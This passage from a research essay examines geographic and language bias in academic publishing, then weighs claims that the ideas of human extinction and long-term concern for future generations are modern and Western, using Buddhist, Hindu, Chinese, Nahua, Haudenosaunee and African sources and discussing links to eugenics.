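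The experiments suggest that reviewers who read a piece of work mark it down only slightly, if at all, because of the author's country. There is somewhat stronger evidence that a famous university helps, although a similar study at the *American Economic Review* found no advantage. On this evidence, a researcher in Nairobi would be in much the same position as one at a little-known college in Ohio.

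### Who gets cited, and whose ideas catch on

These experiments can't detect when people never open a paper, or read it and then cite someone else, but citation records can to some extent. Skopec and colleagues note that North America and Europe receive more than three-quarters of the world's citations, while Africa, South America and Oceania together receive less than 5%. The gap partly reflects how much each region publishes.

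Comparing countries' citation rates is fairer when it accounts for subject matter. If a researcher's country made no difference, other countries should cite Kenyan and Dutch work on similar topics at similar rates. Researchers tested this on nearly 20 million papers published between 1980 and 2012, using the wording of abstracts to measure how similar countries' research was. Other countries cited American work far more than its topics would predict, and the gap between the leading scientific countries and the rest grew over the period.

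China received fewer citations than expected in the 1980s and more than expected in the 2000s, so a country's standing can change within a generation. By 2012, most countries in Africa, the Middle East and South America received about as many citations as their subject matter would predict. The method can't fully separate reputation from quality. If an American laboratory can afford a larger trial than a Peruvian one, other researchers have a good reason to cite the larger trial more.

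Researchers also tend to cite work from their own country. 190researchblog, in *Reassessing scientific dominance*, summarises a study in which Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay measured this "home bias", which inflates China's position in citation rankings. This bias could matter a great deal in existential risk studies, where authors in two countries produce 60% of the publications. Home bias alone would keep most citations in those countries, even if no one had a low opinion of work from elsewhere.

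In *The increasing fragmentation of global science limits the diffusion of ideas*, Gates, Gao and Mane (2024) argue that scientific recognition is splitting along regional and cultural lines, and that an account based only on Western dominance leaves this out. In their view, a scholar whom nobody in Boston cites may still be well known across Latin America.

Working with people abroad may help research get cited. *Disentangling the collaboration premium* found that geographic spread was the kind of team diversity most consistently linked to citations. But the study is descriptive, so it can't show that the spread causes the citations, and researchers who are already prominent may find it easier to attract foreign partners.

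Citations are weak evidence of whether an idea was new. Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, tried to measure novelty directly, using the dissertations of about 1.2 million people who earned doctorates in the United States between 1977 and 2015. They used software to pick out the meaningful concepts in each dissertation and recorded when two concepts first appeared together. Lilian Bruch's thesis, for example, was the first to link "HIV" with "monkeys". They then counted how often later dissertations used each new pair, and found that about half of the pairs never appeared again.

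Women and nonwhite students introduced more new pairs of concepts than men and white students, but other people took up each of their pairs less often. Women's pairs were taken up less partly because they tended to connect more distant concepts, and such connections are taken up less often no matter who makes them. After accounting for novelty, uptake, year, university and discipline, students whose race was underrepresented in their discipline had about 25% lower odds of becoming research faculty.

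This finding only loosely matches the complaint that outsiders' ideas go unnoticed. Hofstra and colleagues inferred race and gender from names and did not study nationality. Everyone in the data had a doctorate from an American university, which a researcher in Lagos may not have. They also found no clear link between how underrepresented a student's race was in a discipline and how often others took up the student's ideas, although they did find one for gender. And some of the new pairs of concepts that nobody repeated were probably not good ideas.

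### The cost of working in English

Language is a separate obstacle, and the evidence on it is more consistent. Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023), in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, surveyed 908 environmental scientists from Bangladesh, Bolivia, Britain, Japan, Nepal, Nigeria, Spain and Ukraine. They chose countries with different combinations of income and English proficiency to separate the effects of language from those of income.

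Among researchers who had published one paper in English, those from countries with low English proficiency took about 91% longer to read an English paper than native speakers did, and those from countries with moderate proficiency took 47% longer. Amano and colleagues estimate that a doctoral student can lose up to 19 working days a year to slower reading. Non-native speakers also took 30% to 50% longer to write a first paper. The disadvantage in writing disappeared later in their careers, but many still read more slowly. They read and wrote faster in their own languages than native English speakers did in English, so the extra time was not due to a lack of skill.

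| Experience reported | Low or moderate English proficiency | Native English speakers |
|---|---|---|
| A journal had rejected a paper because of its English (people with one English paper) | 36–38% | 14% |
| Reviewers or editors often or always asked for better English | about 43% | 3% |

In Japan and Spain, about 30% of early-career researchers often or always avoided English-language conferences because of the language. About half usually avoided giving talks at them.

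These are people's own estimates, and a scientist may blame her English for a rejection that had other causes. The survey may also understate the problem, because it included only people who had published a paper in English as first author and so missed anyone who gave up before then. *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers*, a study of Colombian biologists, found that writing an article in English took them about 97 extra hours, again by their own estimate. They still seemed to prefer reading and writing articles in English, presumably because English articles reach more readers. Those from wealthier backgrounds also tended to have better English, so the burden falls hardest on people with less money.

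These differences are large, unlike most of those in the experiments, and they do not follow the division between North and South. A researcher in Kyoto has to put extra effort into working in English, while one in Lagos who was educated in English may need little extra effort and still find that people ignore her for other reasons. A journal that rejects an unclear paper is not necessarily prejudiced, even if the author would have written it well in Japanese.

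### What carries over to a small, funder-driven field

None of these studies tested existential risk research. The findings on language apply to it most easily, because reading, writing and speaking English take the same effort whatever the subject. Jehn and colleagues add that the field's conferences take place almost entirely in the United Kingdom and the United States, so people who struggle with talks in English face travel costs as well. The survey by Amano and colleagues probably predates most use of AI tools to edit English. These tools may have made writing easier since then, but they help less with informal conversation.

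The near-absence of bias in Nielsen's experiment is harder to apply to long-term risk research because the participants had agreed to read whatever the researchers gave them. Much of the field's work, especially on AI, appears on sites such as the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, where people choose what to read. Someone scrolling through titles there is more likely to rely on names they recognise. The experiment's question about opening the full paper comes closest to that situation, but its estimates were less precise than those for the abstract scores.

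Being at a famous university could help more in this field than at a computer science conference. There are so few institutes that a reviewer can infer a good deal from an affiliation about who trained the author and who has already read the draft. Hiding the author's name may not help much if only a dozen people could have written the paper. But it is also easier to get to know people in a small field, and one good collaborator in Cambridge might help an outsider more than the average effects in these studies suggest.

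The citation figures are a weaker guide because the large comparison of citations and subject matter ended in 2012, when only a handful of papers used the field's terms each year. Someone could repeat that comparison, or apply Hofstra's method, on the 1,105 documents in the Jehn review, but these probably have too few authors from outside the OECD for the results to mean much.

The biggest gap is that none of the experiments tested grant decisions, and Nielsen and colleagues say explicitly that their results may not apply to such decisions. Grant decisions matter in existential risk studies because a few funders determine which projects happen at all. One of these funders, Open Philanthropy, paid for the Jehn review.

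Small biases can matter more when few applicants succeed. Suppose that assessors' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that a funder supports the top 5% of proposals. If assessors mark proposals from one region down by 4.5 points, the gap that Harris found for relevance, the chance of success for an equally good proposal from that region falls from 5% to about 3%. A difference that no single assessor would notice could therefore lose the region about two-fifths of its grants. This is only an illustration, because the standard deviation is invented and the gap comes from clinicians reading about tuberculosis and methadone.

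A funder could test this fairly easily in the first round of applications by hiding applicants' names and locations from half of its reviewers and comparing the scores, as the computer science conference did with authors' names. It would need to pool several years of results, because a few dozen applications from outside the main countries would be too few to detect an effect of this size.

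## Is human extinction a modern Western idea?

Researchers who read mostly English-language work can misjudge how old an idea is as well as how good a paper is. Thomas Moynihan (2020) makes the boldest claim of novelty in the field's histories, writing in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* that the idea of human extinction "did not, and could not, exist until a few centuries ago". He is a historian of ideas who has worked with institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, and Beard and Torres draw on his research.

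He accepts that people have probably always told stories about the end of the world. His claim is about the more specific idea that humans and everything they value might vanish for good, for no reason, while the physical universe carries on without them. He argues that in the older stories something of value always survives, whether in an afterlife, in the gods or in a new creation.

According to Moynihan, philosophers before about 1600 drew no clear line between ethics and physics, and believed that nature eventually restores whatever it loses. Plato wrote of cataclysms that had wiped out earlier versions of humanity, but he saw them as part of an endless cycle. The Roman poet Lucretius thought our world would die and time would remake it. Seventeenth-century astronomers accepted that planets could perish, but most assumed that the universe was full of planets with human-like inhabitants,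 so the loss of one hardly mattered. In the 1770s the French philosopher Baron d'Holbach wrote that if something destroyed the Earth, our species would disappear forever. In the same decade the astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated the chance of a comet hitting us. During the nineteenth century, people increasingly saw space as empty and extinction as a tragedy, and after 1945 nuclear weapons made extinction a matter of policy.

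The words "could not" are hard to reconcile with Moynihan's own timeline. He reports that theologians around 1300, such as William of Ockham, imagined a possible world without any human minds, though they believed God would never make one. So some medieval Europeans could picture the absence of humanity. They had no reason to think it might happen, but that is a much weaker claim than saying they could not imagine it.

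The timeline also covers very little of the world. Moynihan credits the Persian theologian al-Ghazali, writing around 1100, with judging what is possible by logical coherence rather than past experience, which later helped people think about unprecedented disasters. He adds that Europeans needed Hindu-Arabic numerals to calculate with long spans of time. But every ancient thinker he names is Greek or Roman, though he makes a general claim about "ancient mythologies".

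### Four reasons, and where they apply

Beard and Torres give four reasons why the idea came so late. They take these from Moynihan, so their agreement with him is not independent evidence.

First, naturalists largely denied that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. According to Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, medieval scholars explained fossils as "jokes of nature", stones that happened to imitate animals. The English naturalist John Ray later accepted that fossils came from living things, but insisted that the unfamiliar ones must still be alive somewhere unexplored. This denial came from Greek philosophy and Christian theology, so it applies to Europe. People elsewhere probably lacked proof of extinction too, since neither history names anyone outside Europe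 who had shown that a species was extinct.

The second reason is that people saw humans as separate from the rest of nature until Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. This fits Christian Europe far better than most of Asia. Hindus and Buddhists believed that a person could have been an animal in an earlier life. The opening chapter of the *Liezi*, a Daoist classic, lists a series of transformations in which a leopard gives birth to a horse and a horse to a human.

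Even in Europe, the idea of human extinction is older than Darwin's book, as d'Holbach and Mary Shelley had both described it decades earlier. Moynihan adds that early evolutionary theory made people more confident, because they assumed that such an adaptable species would keep improving, and that they came to fear degeneration more than extinction.

Third, religious doctrines about the end of time dominated people's thinking about humanity's fate until the nineteenth century, as Émile Torres argues in Salon's *We're all gonna die!*. Christians believed that every human being was immortal and that God's plan needed people in it, so "human extinction" seemed to them a contradiction in terms. Other religions' doctrines about the end did not all have this effect, since someone who believes that worlds regularly burn up can easily imagine a world without people.

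Only the fourth reason applies everywhere. Until the second half of the twentieth century, the only thing scientists agreed could kill everyone was the slow death of the sun, which physicists had predicted since the 1850s. Torres says that almost nobody connected even the bombing of Hiroshima with extinction. That changed in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands was two and a half times as powerful as planned and scattered radioactive particles as far as India and Europe. Scientists proposed in 1980 that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, and found the crater a decade later. Nobody in Beijing or Baghdad had such evidence any earlier. This lack of evidence explains why people did not expect extinction, but it doesn't show that they could not conceive of it. Torres illustrates the same distinction with unicorns, since we can easily imagine them but never expect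 to ride one.

### Ends of the world outside Europe

Beard and Torres say that older stories about global catastrophe "invariably" end with humanity surviving, whether on Earth, in an afterlife or through cosmic rebirth. An existential catastrophe, by contrast, is total, irreversible and natural, in the sense that it follows from scientific laws. No ancient text could strictly meet that last condition. A fairer test is whether the end comes from the way the world works or from a god's decision.

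The best-known stories of humanity's destruction don't describe extinction, because someone survives. In *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Beard and Hobson (2024) describe stories told around the Mediterranean and across southern Asia in which a god or gods send a flood to destroy humanity. One man, called Manu in the Hindu version and Noah in the Bible, gets a warning, builds a boat and repopulates the earth.

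Early Buddhists described a more thorough destruction. In the *Discourse on the Seven Suns*, part of the Pali canon, the Buddha foretells a time when the rain will stop and the plants will die. More suns then appear one by one, drying up the rivers, the lakes and finally the oceans. When the seventh sun rises, the earth burns so completely that no ash remains. No god orders this, and the Buddha's lesson is that nothing in the world lasts. But according to another early discourse, most beings pass into a heaven of light when a world ends, and return when a new one forms. The process is also not entirely natural in the modern sense. Buddhaghosa, a fifth-century commentator, wrote that fire, water or wind destroys the world depending on whether greed, hatred or delusion has become strongest in people.

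The *Vishnu Purana*, a Hindu scripture, describes a similar sequence directed by a god. After 4.32 billion years, a century of drought begins. Vishnu drinks up the waters, seven suns burn the earth, and rain then floods what is left. The creator Brahma sleeps for another 4.32 billion years, then makes the world again.

The Persian philosopher Ibn Sina (Avicenna) described mass death without invoking divine punishment. In a section of his encyclopaedia *The Healing* on the weather and the earth, written in the early eleventh century, he discussed catastrophes in which water, fire or another element overwhelms the land and kills the animals and plants there. He thought that living things, including humans, could then form again without parents, given the right mixture of elements. Ibn Rushd, a twelfth-century philosopher in Muslim Spain, rejected this and held that humans come only from humans,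 so on his view a complete extinction would be permanent. He did not expect one, because he followed Aristotle in thinking that species are eternal.

A belief from central Mexico fits Beard and Torres's generalisation even less well. Every 52 years, people there put out their fires and waited at night for priests to kindle a new one. The *Florentine Codex*, which the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled with Nahua scholars in the sixteenth century, records their fear that if the priests failed, the sun would never rise again and demons would come down and eat everyone. This end is total and permanent, with no survival or rebirth, and people could prevent it. However, its cause is supernatural, and a friar's project may have coloured the account.

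The closest match to the modern idea comes from the *Liezi*. A man from the state of Qi cannot eat or sleep for fear that the sky will fall. In 5000yan's *杞人忧天 (The Man of Qi Fears the Sky)*, a popular retelling, a friend explains that the sky is only air, the stars are glowing gas, and the earth is piled-up soil that fills every space. Both men go away happy. The story became a Chinese idiom for needless worry.

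The discussion continues in the *Liezi* itself, where a thinker called Changluzi laughs at the friend's reasoning. If heaven and earth are only heaps of air and soil, he asks, how can anyone say they will never break apart? He calls them a tiny thing in the void. He thinks it is too early to worry about their end, but says that they must eventually perish and that anyone alive at the time would have good reason to be afraid. The sage Liezi then says that nobody can know whether heaven and earth will perish, and that he sees no point in worrying about it.

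Changluzi infers from what the world is made of that everything people live on will end. He mentions no god, judgement or renewal. His argument resembles the one nineteenth-century physicists made about the sun, though he used no measurements.

The age of the passage is uncertain. Cleary (2009), in *The Book of Master Lie*, calls the whole book a classic "of uncertain origin and history", and many scholars date the compilation of the present version to around the fourth century CE. According to Zhou Daxing (周大興), in *《列子‧天瑞篇》的有生有化、不生不化說*, scholars have generally found fewer signs of forgery in the opening chapter, which contains this story, than in a later one on the philosopher Yang Zhu. Even if the passage dates from the fourth century, it is about fourteen centuries older than d'Holbach's remark.

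It is still not a clear statement of human extinction. The man of Qi worries about his own safety, and nobody mentions humanity as a species. The introduction to *The Book of Lieh-tzu*, an English translation, also explains that Chinese philosophers of every school saw heaven, earth and all things as following a regular course of growth and decay, like the seasons. A sceptic could therefore say that the text implies a return, as spring follows winter, but Changluzi does not say so.

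| Account | Total? | Natural? | Irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood stories | No, a few people survive | No | No |
| Buddhist seven suns | Yes, on this earth | Partly | No |
| *Vishnu Purana* | Yes, on this earth | No | No |
| Ibn Sina | Possibly | Yes | No |
| *Florentine Codex* | Yes | No | Yes |
| Changluzi in the *Liezi* | Yes | Yes | No return mentioned |
| D'Holbach, 1770s | Yes | Yes | Yes |

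### The part that is true by definition

Most of the older accounts do not meet the criterion in the last column, and the definition alone rules many of them out, without any historical research. In a cyclical cosmology, worlds end and begin again. If extinction has to be irreversible to count, nobody who holds such a cosmology can believe in extinction, however vividly they describe the death of every human being.

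In a Salon essay, Torres distinguishes a weak sense of extinction, which is temporary, from a strong sense, which is permanent. The weak sense is ancient even in Europe. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes, born around 570 BCE, inferred from fossils of sea creatures found on Malta and Paros that the earth alternates between wet and dry phases, and that every wet phase kills all humans, who later emerge again. When Beard and Torres write that "the very idea" of human extinction is recent, they can only mean the strong sense.

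The same problem would arise if we defined death as the permanent end of a person, because we would have to conclude that people who believe in reincarnation have no idea of death. They still hold funerals and avoid things that could kill them, so it would be more informative to say that they understand death and disagree about what follows it.

However, Moynihan has a good reason to insist that extinction be permanent. If humanity always comes back, its destruction is a smaller loss, and there is less point in preventing it. He thinks this is why Europeans could discuss the end of planets so calmly. For researchers who care mainly about the loss of the entire future, a temporary extinction is a different kind of event. So the definition is defensible, but it should not be presented as a discovery about what people in the past were able to think.

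Buddhists and Hindus could conceive of permanent endings. A person who achieves liberation leaves the cycle of rebirth for good. In one early Buddhist discourse, a wanderer named Uttiya asks the Buddha whether the whole world will escape in this way, or half of it, or a third. The Buddha does not answer. The question is about salvation rather than disaster, but if the whole world did escape, no more humans would be born.

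Believing in cycles did not necessarily make people passive either. Some Buddhists who expected their religion to decline worked hard to preserve its texts for a distant age.

Moynihan's main reply to examples like these is that apocalypse and extinction are different ideas. In his words, "apocalypse secures a sense of an ending" while extinction "anticipates the ending of sense". As Hear This Idea summarises his book, the word "apocalypse" comes from words for unveiling. An apocalypse reveals the universe's moral order, since the wicked get what they deserve and the good usually live on elsewhere. Extinction reveals nothing and leaves nobody to make moral judgements.

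This argument works well against the Book of Revelation, and against anyone who dismisses modern research as the latest version of an old prophecy. It works less well against the seven suns, which punish nobody, though Buddhaghosa's commentary brings morality back in. It hardly works against Changluzi, who describes heaps of matter coming apart. Moynihan could fairly reply that Changluzi never considers what would be lost, but then the missing idea would be that extinction is a moral catastrophe, not that it could happen. The fear in the *Florentine Codex* supports part of Moynihan's argument, because people who believed that the end would be permanent did feel responsible for preventing it. It also undermines his chronology, because they felt this way without the influence of the Enlightenment.

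Both historians have also made narrower claims. In Salon, Torres says that two centuries ago nearly everyone "in the Western world" would have thought human extinction impossible, and that the strong sense entered "Western thought" in the nineteenth century. Hear This Idea quotes a magazine article in which Moynihan limits his claim about indestructible value to "most of Western history". These claims are much safer, because European and American texts are the right evidence for them. But the qualification is easy to drop. The line under the Salon headline refers to "most of human history", and Torres ends by saying that extinction has never been so salient "in any human society".

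To defend the wider claim, historians would have to look for counterexamples in Sanskrit, Pali, Arabic and Chinese, and in oral traditions that were written down only recently, if at all. A handful of passages can't show what all those people thought, but they make it very doubtful that the idea "could not exist", and they refute the claim that older stories always end in survival or renewal. D'Holbach may still have been the first person to say plainly that the human species could vanish forever through natural causes. Lalande's calculation is a safer candidate for something new to the world, because none of the older authors discussed here tried to work out how likely the end was.

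### Extinction and eugenics

If the scientific version of the idea did develop mainly in Europe and North America, it developed alongside those societies' views about race and class. Moynihan presents the discovery of extinction as one of humanity's "crowning achievements". Tyler Austin Harper, who teaches environmental studies at Bates College, reviewed Moynihan's book in *Elites Against Extinction* (2021). Harper objects that the book never uses the word "eugenics", although many of the British writers who worried most about humanity's survival wanted to control who had children.

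One of Harper's main examples is the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. Moynihan credits Haldane and the physicist J. D. Bernal with the first coherent synthesis of ideas about existential risk and humanity's long-term potential, around 1930. Harper points out that in *Daedalus* (1923), Haldane imagined a future in which growing embryos outside the womb had saved civilisation from the high birth rate of "less desirable" people. The biologist Julian Huxley warned in a 1936 lecture that without eugenics humanity would "gradually destroy itself". In 1928 a doctor named Charles Bond had gone further, arguing that "we ought to welcome the extinction of the degenerate race", by which he meant the poor.

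Harper's evidence is stronger for some of these writers than for others. Huxley was talking about the fate of the species. Several of the others feared the decline of Britain, of European civilisation or of the upper classes, which they described in the language of survival. Harper also concedes that the movement was mixed. Haldane opposed imperialism and died an Indian citizen, and Huxley spoke out against the Nazis' racial programme. Harper says he does not think today's researchers are villains, and he calls an article by Torres about Bostrom "rather hyperbolic". He argues that historians who present these people as pioneers should say what they wanted to save humanity from. That seems right, especially because Moynihan ends his book by recommending "bioenhancement" as the way to avoid extinction.

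The connection is absent from parts of this history. D'Holbach and Lalande wrote a century before Francis Galton launched the eugenics movement in 1883, and the physicists who warned about hydrogen bombs in the 1950s were worried about radioactive fallout. But Beard and Torres find similar prejudices among other early authors who imagined the end of humanity. They describe Byron, the geologist Alexander Winchell and H. G. Wells as deeply enmeshed in the racist hierarchy of the nineteenth century, and note that Wells was a eugenicist.

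Beard and Torres make the same criticism of two American books from 1948, William Vogt's *Road to Survival* and Fairfield Osborn's *Our Plundered Planet*. These were among the first book-length studies of how civilisation might collapse, and they warned of soil erosion, pollution and population growth. Both books, they write, were "dripping with racial prejudice and colonial interests" in the survival of "The West". They quote no passages in support, but Vogt did write in his book that extensive famines in China might be desirable from the point of view of the world, and even indispensable.

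## Is concern for distant generations new?

People can care about distant generations without wondering whether humanity might die out. Longtermism could therefore have older roots than the idea of human extinction, and some of its parts may be much older than others.

In his *New York Times* essay *The Case for Longtermism*, MacAskill argues for longtermism on the grounds that future people matter, there may be a great many of them, and people alive today can improve their lives. He adds that distance in time makes no difference to how bad a harm is. If a hiker leaves broken glass on a path and a child cuts herself on it, the injury is as bad a century from now as it would be next week.

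Longtermists also think that helping future people should outweigh most other aims, but they differ on how far to take this. In the essay, MacAskill calls it "a key moral priority" and denies that we must sacrifice the present for it. In his paper with Greaves and Thornley, he treats long-run effects as the most important feature of many decisions. *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a critique in The New Republic, describes a more extreme view, in which our "highest ethical duty" is to improve humanity's odds of long-term survival, however slightly.

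We can look for five claims in older traditions: that future people matter, that they matter equally however distant they are, that the future may be vast, that we can affect it, and that concern for it should outweigh most other aims.

The last claim depends heavily on numbers. MacAskill estimates that all the humans born so far have lived about four trillion years between them. If humanity lasts another million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, with only a tenth of today's population (800 million people), future people will live another 800 trillion years, or 99.5% of the total. If each of them lives for 80 years, ten trillion people are still to come. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save ten million lives on average. This calculation counts a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a death, which many philosophers reject.

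### Buddhist scriptures for a distant age

*Ancient precedents of longtermist thinking*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares longtermism with Buddhism. Its author, who claims no expertise in the subject, had assumed that longtermism needed modern ethics and astronomy, but changed their mind after reading about Buddhist ideas of time.

Buddhists measure cosmic time in kalpas, or aeons, during which a world forms, lasts and comes to an end. In early texts, the Buddha describes the length of a kalpa with an image rather than a figure. If someone brushed a mountain of solid rock, several miles high, with a fine cloth once every hundred years, the mountain would wear away before the kalpa was over.

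Maitreya, the next Buddha, will come after people have forgotten the present Buddha's teaching. According to an early discourse, the decline starts when a king fails to provide for the poor. Theft and then violence spread, and over many generations the human lifespan shrinks from 80,000 years to ten. For seven days people hunt each other like animals. Those who hid in forests and caves then come out and agree to stop killing, and lifespans slowly lengthen again. Maitreya arrives once they are back to 80,000 years. East Asian Buddhists commonly place his arrival 5.67 billion years in the future.

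The forum post's main evidence is two large projects to preserve Buddhist scriptures, which its author says were explicitly intended for future generations. Historical records support that claim for only one of them.

At Fangshan, near modern Beijing, a monk called Jingwan began carving Buddhist scriptures into stone in the early seventh century. A few decades earlier, an emperor in northern China had ordered the destruction of Buddhist temples and texts. In an inscription from 628, Jingwan calculated that the final age of the Buddhist teaching had begun 75 years before. He sealed the slabs in caves, and another inscription asks people not to open them as long as the world still has scriptures. His successors kept carving, with interruptions, for about a thousand years and produced more than 14,000 slabs. The art historian Lothar Ledderose called one of his papers on the site "Carving Sutras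 into Stone before the Catastrophe". Many later donors also hoped to earn religious merit for themselves and their parents, but Jingwan clearly meant the slabs as a backup for people who had no other scriptures left.

The other project, the Tripitaka Koreana, had a more urgent purpose. It is a set of more than 80,000 wooden printing blocks, carved in the thirteenth century after the Mongols invaded Korea and burned an earlier set. In 1237 the official Yi Kyu-bo wrote a prayer for the king and his ministers, asking the Buddhas to drive the Mongols out. He reminded the Buddhas that another invading army had withdrawn after Koreans vowed to carve the earlier set. The blocks have been useful to later generations, but that isn't evidence that the court had those generations in mind.

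In 1007 the Japanese statesman Fujiwara no Michinaga buried scriptures on a mountain so that they would emerge when Maitreya came, and he prayed that he would be there himself. Belief in rebirth blurs the line between concern for future people and concern for oneself. MacAskill also blurs it when he opens his essay by asking readers to imagine being reincarnated as every human in turn.

Some Buddhists argued for impartiality. Śāntideva, an eighth-century Indian monk, asked why we protect ourselves from future pain when it doesn't hurt us now. He argued that if we have reason to prevent a later self's suffering, we have the same reason to prevent somebody else's, because suffering is bad regardless of whose it is. He didn't apply this to distant generations in particular, but it would be hard to accept his argument and still care less about people because they live later. He also wished to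 remain in the world for as long as space endures, to relieve suffering.

So these Buddhists thought that future beings mattered, that the future was immense and that people could help those living in it. Śāntideva comes close to saying that distance in time is irrelevant. However, nobody in this tradition seems to have argued that the future should come first because more people will live in it. Buddhists usually hold that beings are already countless and keep being reborn somewhere, so the end of humanity would not prevent trillions of them from existing. But Buddhists could fear vast suffering if the teaching disappeared, as the forum post's author notes.

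The author also says that Buddhists can't save future beings as a group, because each must find liberation through their own practice. That is truer of some schools than others, since Mahayana Buddhists vow to save all beings. A commenter objected to the comparison on different grounds. Many longtermists believe that this is an unusually dangerous period and that the risk will fall if we get through it. The commenter thought this was closer to expecting an imminent end of the world than to believing in slow Buddhist cycles, but also pointed out that some Buddhists had expected Maitreya to arrive at any moment, or claimed to be him.

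### The Great Law and the seventh generation

Longtermists and environmentalists more often cite the Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of Native American nations whom the French called the Iroquois. Five nations in what is now New York State made peace under a founder known as the Peacemaker, at a date estimated at between 1142 and about 1500. A sixth nation joined in the eighteenth century. Their constitution, the Great Law, was oral. According to Parker's *The Constitution of the Five Nations* (1916), certain chiefs took on the task of learning the law and passing it on.

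Most people quote the English text of the Iroquois constitution by Arthur Parker, an archaeologist at the New York State Museum. It draws heavily on a manuscript that Seth Newhouse, who had an Onondaga mother and a Mohawk father, arranged in 1885. Murphy's *About the Iroquois Constitution* reprints Parker's text online and insists that the law predates any European influence. That may be true of the confederacy, but nobody can show that each sentence of the text goes back to the fourteenth or fifteenth century.

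In Article 28, the other chiefs tell a new chief at his installation to "have always in view not only the present but also the coming generations". These include people whose faces are still "beneath the surface of the ground", whom the article calls "the unborn of the future Nation". Article 57 binds the five nations to make laws together for the benefit of future generations.

Parker's text doesn't mention a seventh generation. The number seven comes up in a different instruction, that a chief's skin should be "seven spans" thick so that he can put up with anger and criticism. Wood, in *Seventh Generation Sustainability*, an essay for the National Association of Scholars in the United States, suspects that the principle is a modern myth. He traces its popularity partly to Seventh Generation, a company that sells detergent and nappies. Its founder, Jeffrey Hollender, said that a Native American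 employee suggested the name and told him that the Great Law required people to consider how every decision would affect the next seven generations. Wood couldn't find those words in the law. He suggests that the employee may have misremembered the passage about thick skin, or that somebody made the line up, though he leaves open whether there was an older oral tradition.

The company can't be the source of the principle, because it started in the late 1980s. Oren Lyons, a faithkeeper (a ceremonial and spiritual office) of the Onondaga Nation, had already written in a 1980 book chapter that chiefs must relate every decision to the well-being of the seventh generation to come. He then brought the phrase to a national audience in a television interview with Bill Moyers, *Oren Lyons the Faithkeeper* (1991), which is preserved in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting.

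Lyons also probably did not confuse the two sevens, because he has used both in the same speech. Lyons (2008), in *Looking Toward the Seventh Generation*, first describes skin seven spans thick, "like the bark of a tree", and then separately gives an instruction to decide on behalf of the seventh generation. He describes the unborn as faces looking up from the earth, "layer upon layer waiting their time", an image much like the one in Article 28. Lyons (2010), in *Scanno*, repeats the instruction in almost the same words, while a quotation from him in PBS's *Ely Parker 1844–1865* has "the seven generations coming" instead of "the seventh". Most likely, either he learned an oral teaching that Newhouse and Parker did not write down, or twentieth-century speakers gave a number to the older duty to the unborn, but it is not possible to tell which from the published texts.

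The number seven may not be meant literally. Kayanesenh Paul Williams is an Onondaga lawyer whose book on the Great Law was reviewed in *Reading Religion*. According to *peacemaking flows*, he explains the phrase as meaning that our thoughts must go beyond what we can physically see. Resilience's *Seventh Generation vs. (sigh) ‘Longtermism’* (2023) offers another reading, in which a child can hold the hand of a great-great-grandparent and, in old age, that of a great-great-grandchild. (That chain spans nine generations. Great-grandparents and great-grandchildren would make seven.) The essay describes the principle as more about feeling kinship across time than about producing sustainable outcomes.

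The Great Law plainly includes the claims that future people matter and that leaders can affect them, but not the idea of a vast future. Taken literally, seven generations are about 175 years, less than 0.02% of the million years in MacAskill's example. The recorded law calls for chiefs to consider both the living and the unborn, without putting either first. Lyons goes further, telling leaders not to think of themselves, their families or even their own generation, but he doesn't argue from the number of future people.

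The phrase "the future Nation" also limits Article 28 to the confederacy's own descendants, although another article offers shelter to any outsider who accepts the Great Peace. Wood jokes about chiefs who calculate the effects of exterminating their neighbours in the fifth and sixth generations, and the Haudenosaunee did destroy several neighbouring nations as political communities in the seventeenth century. The joke is a fair warning against treating a law about one people's descendants as a doctrine about all of humanity, though plenty of people have failed to live up to a principle they sincerely held. Wood also objects that nobody can know what most decisions will do in 150 years. That would count even more against longtermism, since its horizon is thousands of times longer.

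### Ancestors and the unborn in African thought

Many African philosophers describe a community that includes the dead and the unborn as well as the living. Kwasi Wiredu, a Ghanaian philosopher who wrote mainly about the Akan people, said the most pressing duty people owe their ancestors is to leave the land in good condition for those who come later. He thought a traditional African would be baffled by Western philosophers' debates over whether the unborn have rights. The Ethiopian philosopher Workineh Kelbessa explains that the living can't repay their ancestors directly, so they repay them by doing for their successors what their ancestors did for them.

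Longtermists usually base concern for future generations on the interests of future people, whereas Wiredu and Kelbessa base it on a debt to past generations. That debt gives people a reason to act even if they find it hard to picture anyone living in a thousand years. But it is strongest within a family or clan, and gives them less reason to care about strangers' descendants on another continent.

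Africans used the idea in politics long before philosophers wrote about it in journals. In about 1912 a Nigerian chief, usually identified as the Elesi of Odogbolu, told a British committee on West African land that land belongs to a vast family. Many of its members are dead, he said, a few are living, and countless others have yet to be born. He had good reason to tell colonial officials this, because it meant that nobody alive had the right to sell the land.

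In 1969 the Kenyan philosopher John Mbiti argued that traditional Africans saw time as a long past and a present with almost no future. He said that the East African languages he had studied had no verb tenses for events more than about two years ahead. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye replied that Akan has words for the distant future. Mbiti had generalised from a few languages to a continent, and people can plan for a future that their language has no tense for. English, for example, has no future tense in the strict grammatical sense. Mbiti's own account of the dead also gives people a stake in later generations. In that account, a dead person stays close to the family for as long as someone remembers them by name, perhaps for four or five generations.

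In Europe, the Irish politician Edmund Burke expressed a similar idea in 1790, when he called society a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Burke was defending inherited institutions against the French Revolution, so the same view of the generations can support quite different politics.

| Claim | Buddhist sources | Haudenosaunee sources | African sources |
|---|---|---|---|
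| Future people matter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They matter equally however distant | Implied by Śāntideva | Not stated | Not stated |
| The future may be vast | Yes | No | Disputed |
| We can affect it | Yes, by preserving the teaching | Yes, through council decisions | Yes, by caring for the land |
| This outweighs most other aims | Not because of numbers | Close to this in Lyons, but not because of numbers | No, it is one duty among several |

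### How old is the arithmetic?

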